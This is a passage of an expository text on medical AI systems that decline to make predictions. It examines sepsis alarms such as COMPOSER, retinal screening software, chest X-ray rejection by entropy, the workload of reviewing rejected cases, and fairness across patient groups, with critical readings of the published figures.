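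The medical experiment used breast ultrasound images, not genetic data. Genetic data may be harder because many patients will have the same panel result, with no mutation found, so the selector has to accept or reject them as a group.

Suppose the prognosis is wrong for 45% of the rejected patients, and a wider panel costs 0.10 per patient on a scale where the loss from a wrong prognosis is 1. The panel lowers the error rate from 45% to 15% for patients with an untested driver mutation, and leaves it unchanged for patients whose outcome doesn't depend on any gene in the panel. If a share $s$ of the rejected patients has an untested driver mutation, the panel reduces the expected loss by $0.30s$ per patient, which exceeds its cost only if $s$ is more than one third.

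The selector can't estimate $s$ because it can't distinguish the two kinds of patient. A hospital could estimate $s$ by giving the wider panel to a random sample of rejected patients and measuring how much the predictions improve.

### A sepsis alarm that can withhold its prediction

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Several hospitals therefore run software that uses electronic records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. These records often contain typing errors, old measurements and gaps, and the pattern of gaps varies between hospitals.

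COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, can decline to make a prediction from such a record. Every hour, it uses 40 clinical variables to predict whether sepsis will begin in the next 4 to 48 hours. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested it on the records of 515,720 patients from two American health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

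Before each prediction, a neural network compresses the record into a short list of numbers, $h$. COMPOSER compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients about to develop sepsis and one from patients who weren't. The strangeness of the new record relative to a set is

$$\eta=-\sum_j\frac{h\cdot h_j}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert},$$

where $h_j$ are the stored examples. Each term measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. COMPOSER then computes a conformal p-value for each set. If both are 0.05 or less, it marks that hour as *indeterminate* and gives no risk score. A record that resembles either set gets a prediction.

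The usual 5% limit on rejecting ordinary inputs doesn't hold for COMPOSER, because Shashikumar and colleagues took its stored examples from the training data and selected those with few missing values and small prediction errors. A typical patient's record may well look unusual compared with these examples. In the six groups of patients they studied, COMPOSER gave no prediction for 14% to 25% of the hours. It probably also rejects some familiar records just because the model does badly on similar ones, since the examples were selected partly by prediction error.

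COMPOSER rejected about 20% of the hours when sepsis was not approaching and 8% of the hours when it was. The researchers wanted this difference, since a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. A rejection is rarely final, because the model runs again an hour later. In the median group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant hour rejected.

In the intensive care units of the second health system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network that used the same variables. For a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. In the system's emergency departments, COMPOSER reduced false alarms by 78%. But the ordinary network lacked both the conformal step, which rejects inputs, and another new part of COMPOSER, a layer that gives old measurements less weight. Without a test of COMPOSER with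 only the conformal step removed, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from rejection.

The size of the reduction is also doubtful. In the same intensive care units, 24.3% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary network. With shares this close, an 85% fall in false alarms would mean that correct alarms fell by about 84%. But the paper's method implies that both models caught about 80% of cases, so correct alarms can't have fallen that much. The two measures probably count alarms differently.

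Shashikumar and colleagues leave open what a clinician should do with an indeterminate case, and say it isn't obvious how to treat it differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that clinicians might order more laboratory tests when a record has many gaps. If staff see only the alarms, they can't tell an indeterminate hour from a safe one.

### The hospital deployment

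Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. The model's alerts went to a nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Of the later group, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

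This was a before-and-after study, without random assignment or a comparison group from the same months. The result depends heavily on the forecast. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points, or 8%. The rest of the reported reduction comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

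Even if COMPOSER did save these lives, the study can't show that rejection contributed. The hospitals introduced the risk score, the alerts and the rejection step together, and no group of patients had the alerts without rejection. The most direct explanation is faster treatment. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Rejection may have helped by keeping alerts rare, at 1.65 per nurse per month, so that nurses took them seriously. Boussina and colleagues didn't test that or measure possible harms to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

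### Passing uncertain scores to a language model

A newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, looks for more information when the risk score is inconclusive. The system, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), still raises an alarm directly for scores above 0.75. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the open language model Mixtral 8x7B searches the clinical notes for signs and symptoms. A separate calculator uses these to rank 19 conditions, including sepsis and others that resemble it, such as heart failure. The system raises an alarm if sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

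Records that the conformal step rejects don't go to the language model, because they have no risk score. The new step deals with ambiguous cases. Like the wider gene panel, it uses extra information, but that information is already in the hospital's files. The system needed only about ten calls to the language model a day.

In a six-week trial in 2024, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the system caught, stayed at 70.8%. The researchers ran the system silently, so the trial didn't test whether it improved patients' outcomes. They counted an alarm as correct if the patient had sepsis and the system ranked it among the top five conditions, but as false only if the system ranked sepsis first for a patient without it. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could raise an alarm that didn't count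 as false, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

When they asked the language model directly whether a patient had sepsis, sensitivity on earlier records was 34.4%, compared with 72.1% when they used it as part of the system with the ranking.

### Retinal photographs that nobody can read

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called *diabetic retinopathy* that can lead to blindness. In screening programmes, staff photograph the retina, and software decides which patients should see an ophthalmologist. A small pupil, a cataract or a dirty lens can make the photograph useless, so most of this software first checks whether the image is clear enough to grade.

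*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies, some of which found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. In one study from a German general practice, the software rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The software also referred 41% of cases, compared with 24% for manual reading.

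Other programs reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports on screening software installed at a community health centre in Punjab, India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The software recognized only four of the 50 as ungradable (a specificity for gradability of 8%), and none of those four had a cataract. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) reports on an older type of program tried in ten Danish general practices. It rejected no images, while human checkers found 18.6% ungradable.

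In a fourth comparison, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues tested two programs on 1,716 patients at a specialized diabetes centre in Germany (*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, 2025). The figures below are for one program, IDx-DR, and include patients without a complete set of photographs.

| Study | Unit | No result from the software | Unreadable to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| German general practice, reviewed by Tran and colleagues | images | 36% | 16% |
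| Poschkamp and colleagues | patients | 33.3% | 29.1% |
| Duggal and colleagues | eyes | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Krogh and colleagues | images | 0% | 18.6% |

A quality check that never rejects anything can be worse than no check, because people may rely on it. The Danish staff had learned to judge the photographs themselves and retake bad ones, but some relied on the software to check quality. The camera showed each photograph for only two seconds, so looking at it properly took an extra step, which Krogh and colleagues suspect some staff skipped.

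The Indian software also seems to have missed more disease than the paper suggests. Duggal and colleagues report that it detected 99.6% of eyes with retinopathy and correctly cleared 64.7% of eyes without it. But the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so it can't have detected more than 66% of the eyes the graders identified. The counts would fit if the two percentages were swapped.

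### How rejected patients change the accuracy figures

In the study by Poschkamp and colleagues, an ophthalmologist examined every patient, including those for whom IDx-DR gave no result. The published percentages imply that 313 patients had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR gave a result for 183 of them and detected the disease in 165. The other 130 got no result because their photographs were missing or unusable, and a sensitivity figure based only on patients with results leaves them out.

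| What happens to the 130 patients without a result | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| the calculation leaves them out | 165 of 183 | 90.2% |
| nobody examines them | 165 of 313 | 52.7% |
| half see an ophthalmologist | 230 of 313 | 73.5% |
| all see an ophthalmologist | 295 of 313 | 94.2% |

Poschkamp and colleagues report the first two figures and describe the second as the real-world result. That description seems too harsh if the clinic refers everybody without a result, as their own screening scenario assumes. The programme would then find a larger share of cases than the software's 90.2%, but it would need many more examinations. It would refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them (63%) because their photographs were missing or unusable.

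The second program, RetCAD, scores every photograph, even those it marks as poor. At its normal threshold, it found only 70.4% of the cases among patients with photographs. Poschkamp and colleagues then lowered the threshold until RetCAD found 93.6%. At this threshold, the clinic would refer 766 patients instead of 900 and miss about as many cases as with IDx-DR. Many of the photographs that IDx-DR rejected were therefore probably informative. The researchers chose the new threshold using the same patients, though, so it may do somewhat worse on others.

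Leaving out poor images also changes the Danish result. With every image included, the software found 14 of 19 eyes with retinopathy, a sensitivity of 73.7%. Without the poor images, it found 12 of 15, or 80.0%. Sensitivity rises only because the exclusion removes four diseased eyes from the count, two of which the software had correctly identified. If the clinics had referred every poor image, they would have found 16 of the 19 eyes, two more than the software found, but the number of images leading to a referral would have risen from 45 to 103. With so few cases, none of these differences is reliable.

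### Chest X-rays and rare findings

A clear photograph can still leave the diagnosis uncertain. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, trained a network to look for four findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Their main method rejects a prediction when its *entropy* is high. For a predicted probability $p$, this is

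$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

They set thresholds on held-out data and tested the method on three collections of X-rays. It rejected between 0.9% and 45.7% of predictions, depending on the collection and the finding. They measured the effect with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than one without it. The AUC rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four. The largest rise was from 75.6% to 78.8%, with 15% of predictions rejected. The largest fall was from 73.3% to 68.0%, for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), with 43% rejected.

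Rejection can lower the AUC because entropy is a poor measure of informativeness when a finding is rare. Only about 2% of the X-rays show consolidation. If the network gives an image a well-calibrated probability of 0.5, that image is about 24 times as likely as the average one to show consolidation, which is very useful for the doctor to know. But its entropy is at the maximum, so the method rejects it. The doctor learns nothing new from an image with a probability of 0.02, since that is about the base rate, yet the method accepts it because its entropy is only 0.10, far below the thresholds of about 0.6 to 0.7.

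Sending the first image to a radiologist still makes sense, because an error there is likely. But after many such rejections, most of the remaining images with the finding may be ones that the network scored low, which can lower the AUC on the accepted images. Judging whether the combined system improves care would also require knowing how well the radiologists read the rejected images, which Aperstein and colleagues didn't measure.

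### What a rejected case costs

The most visible drawback of rejecting inputs is that it takes up clinicians' time. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality Risk* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for predicting whether intensive-care patients with sepsis will die in hospital. The method returns "survival", "nonsurvival", both or neither, and a clinician reviews any case without a single answer.

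| | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,187 | 10,362 |
| Left for a clinician | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Errors as a share of all patients | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Errors as a share of answered patients | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| Errors without rejection | 34.6% | 43.8% |

If each review takes ten minutes, the 1,229 uncertain cases at the first hospital would take about 205 hours. More of the outside hospitals' cases went to review, probably because their patients differed from those in the training data. A hospital that adopts such a model should therefore expect a heavier review workload than the developers had.

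Yang and colleagues quote the error rate as a share of all patients. That is the quantity Chow used, and it makes the model look more reliable than its answers are. At the other hospitals, nearly one answer in five was wrong. The comparison without rejection is also too flattering. Only about 17% of the patients died, so always predicting survival would have been wrong about 17% of the time, much less often than the model without rejection. (Such a rule would be useless for finding patients at risk, which is probably why the researchers accepted more errors overall.)

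Patients who are referred elsewhere may never go. In the Indian study, the health centre referred 64 people, and Duggal and colleagues tried to reach them a month later. They reached 28, of whom only nine had gone for a follow-up visit, five of them to places without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. These people's results showed signs of disease, and someone who hears only that the photograph was unclear has even less reason to travel.

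Low attendance changes which inputs are worth rejecting. Suppose patients with blurred photographs have a 20% chance of disease. Predicting "healthy" for all of them misses the disease in 20%. If only 14% of rejected patients attend an examination (nine in 64), rejection still leaves the disease undetected in about 17%, and it uses up clinic appointments and patients' travel money. Chow's rule treats the rejection cost $d$ as fixed, but here it depends mostly on how likely patients are to miss the follow-up examination.

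It is usually easier to fix a poor photograph while the patient is still there. In one study that Tran and colleagues reviewed, staff at primary care sites got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt, and from 97% when they could use eye drops to widen the pupil. At the Indian site, poor lighting and power cuts had made 26% of images ungradable. Duggal and colleagues report that a dark room, sturdier equipment and better seating raised the gradable share to 95.6%.

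### Which patients the software rejects

Older patients are more likely to go without an answer. In another study in the review by Tran and colleagues, the software could not grade 15% of images from patients over 70, compared with 6% of those from patients under 70. Even in the Danish study, which excluded everybody over 70, patients with ungradable images were older on average (62.7 years, compared with 59.3 for all patients). Cataracts and small pupils are the likely reasons.

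Rejected patients can also be sicker than accepted ones. IDx-DR gave no result for 42% of patients with more than mild retinopathy but only 31% of the others, as calculated from the counts in Poschkamp and colleagues. A clinic that ignored rejected patients would therefore miss a larger share of disease than its overall rejection rate suggests. COMPOSER shows the opposite pattern because its designers tuned it to reject fewer records from patients about to develop sepsis.

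Unequal rejection rates can be fair. If older patients' photographs are harder to read, accepting them at the same rate as younger patients' would give older patients more wrong answers. An older patient who is examined promptly after a rejection may be better off than a younger one whose disease the software misses. Rejection harms patients when it leads to a long wait or no examination.

Rejection can also make the accepted predictions less fair. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They found that rejecting uncertain inputs can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups, and can lower accuracy in some groups.

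Suppose a network has learned to recognize fluid around the lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Among 100 untreated patients with fluid, it detects 40 and misses 60, mostly with high confidence because the images show no drain. If the selector rejects the 50 least certain cases, it might remove 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted patients in this group would fall from 40% to 20%, even if it rose for everybody else. A stricter confidence threshold would lower the group's accuracy further.

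To remedy this, Jones and colleagues trained the network to be about equally accurate in every group before adding rejection. Rejection then improved accuracy in all the groups. This approach requires knowing which groups matter and labelling them in the training data. In the example, that means recording which X-rays show a drain.

Another approach sets separate standards for each group. Yang and colleagues calibrated their model separately on survivors and on patients who died, so that averaging over the many survivors wouldn't obscure a high error rate among the deaths. The same method would work for age groups with enough calibration cases. It controls the error rate in each group, but the group with less predictable patients will still have more cases left for review.

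Checking for unequal treatment requires data on both rejected and accepted patients. Poschkamp and colleagues couldn't compare ethnic groups, because German rules don't routinely allow researchers to record patients' ethnicity. Such differences may well exist, since one program in the review by Tran and colleagues, trained on retinal images from a Chinese population, gave more false positives for Aboriginal Australian patients than for other Australians.
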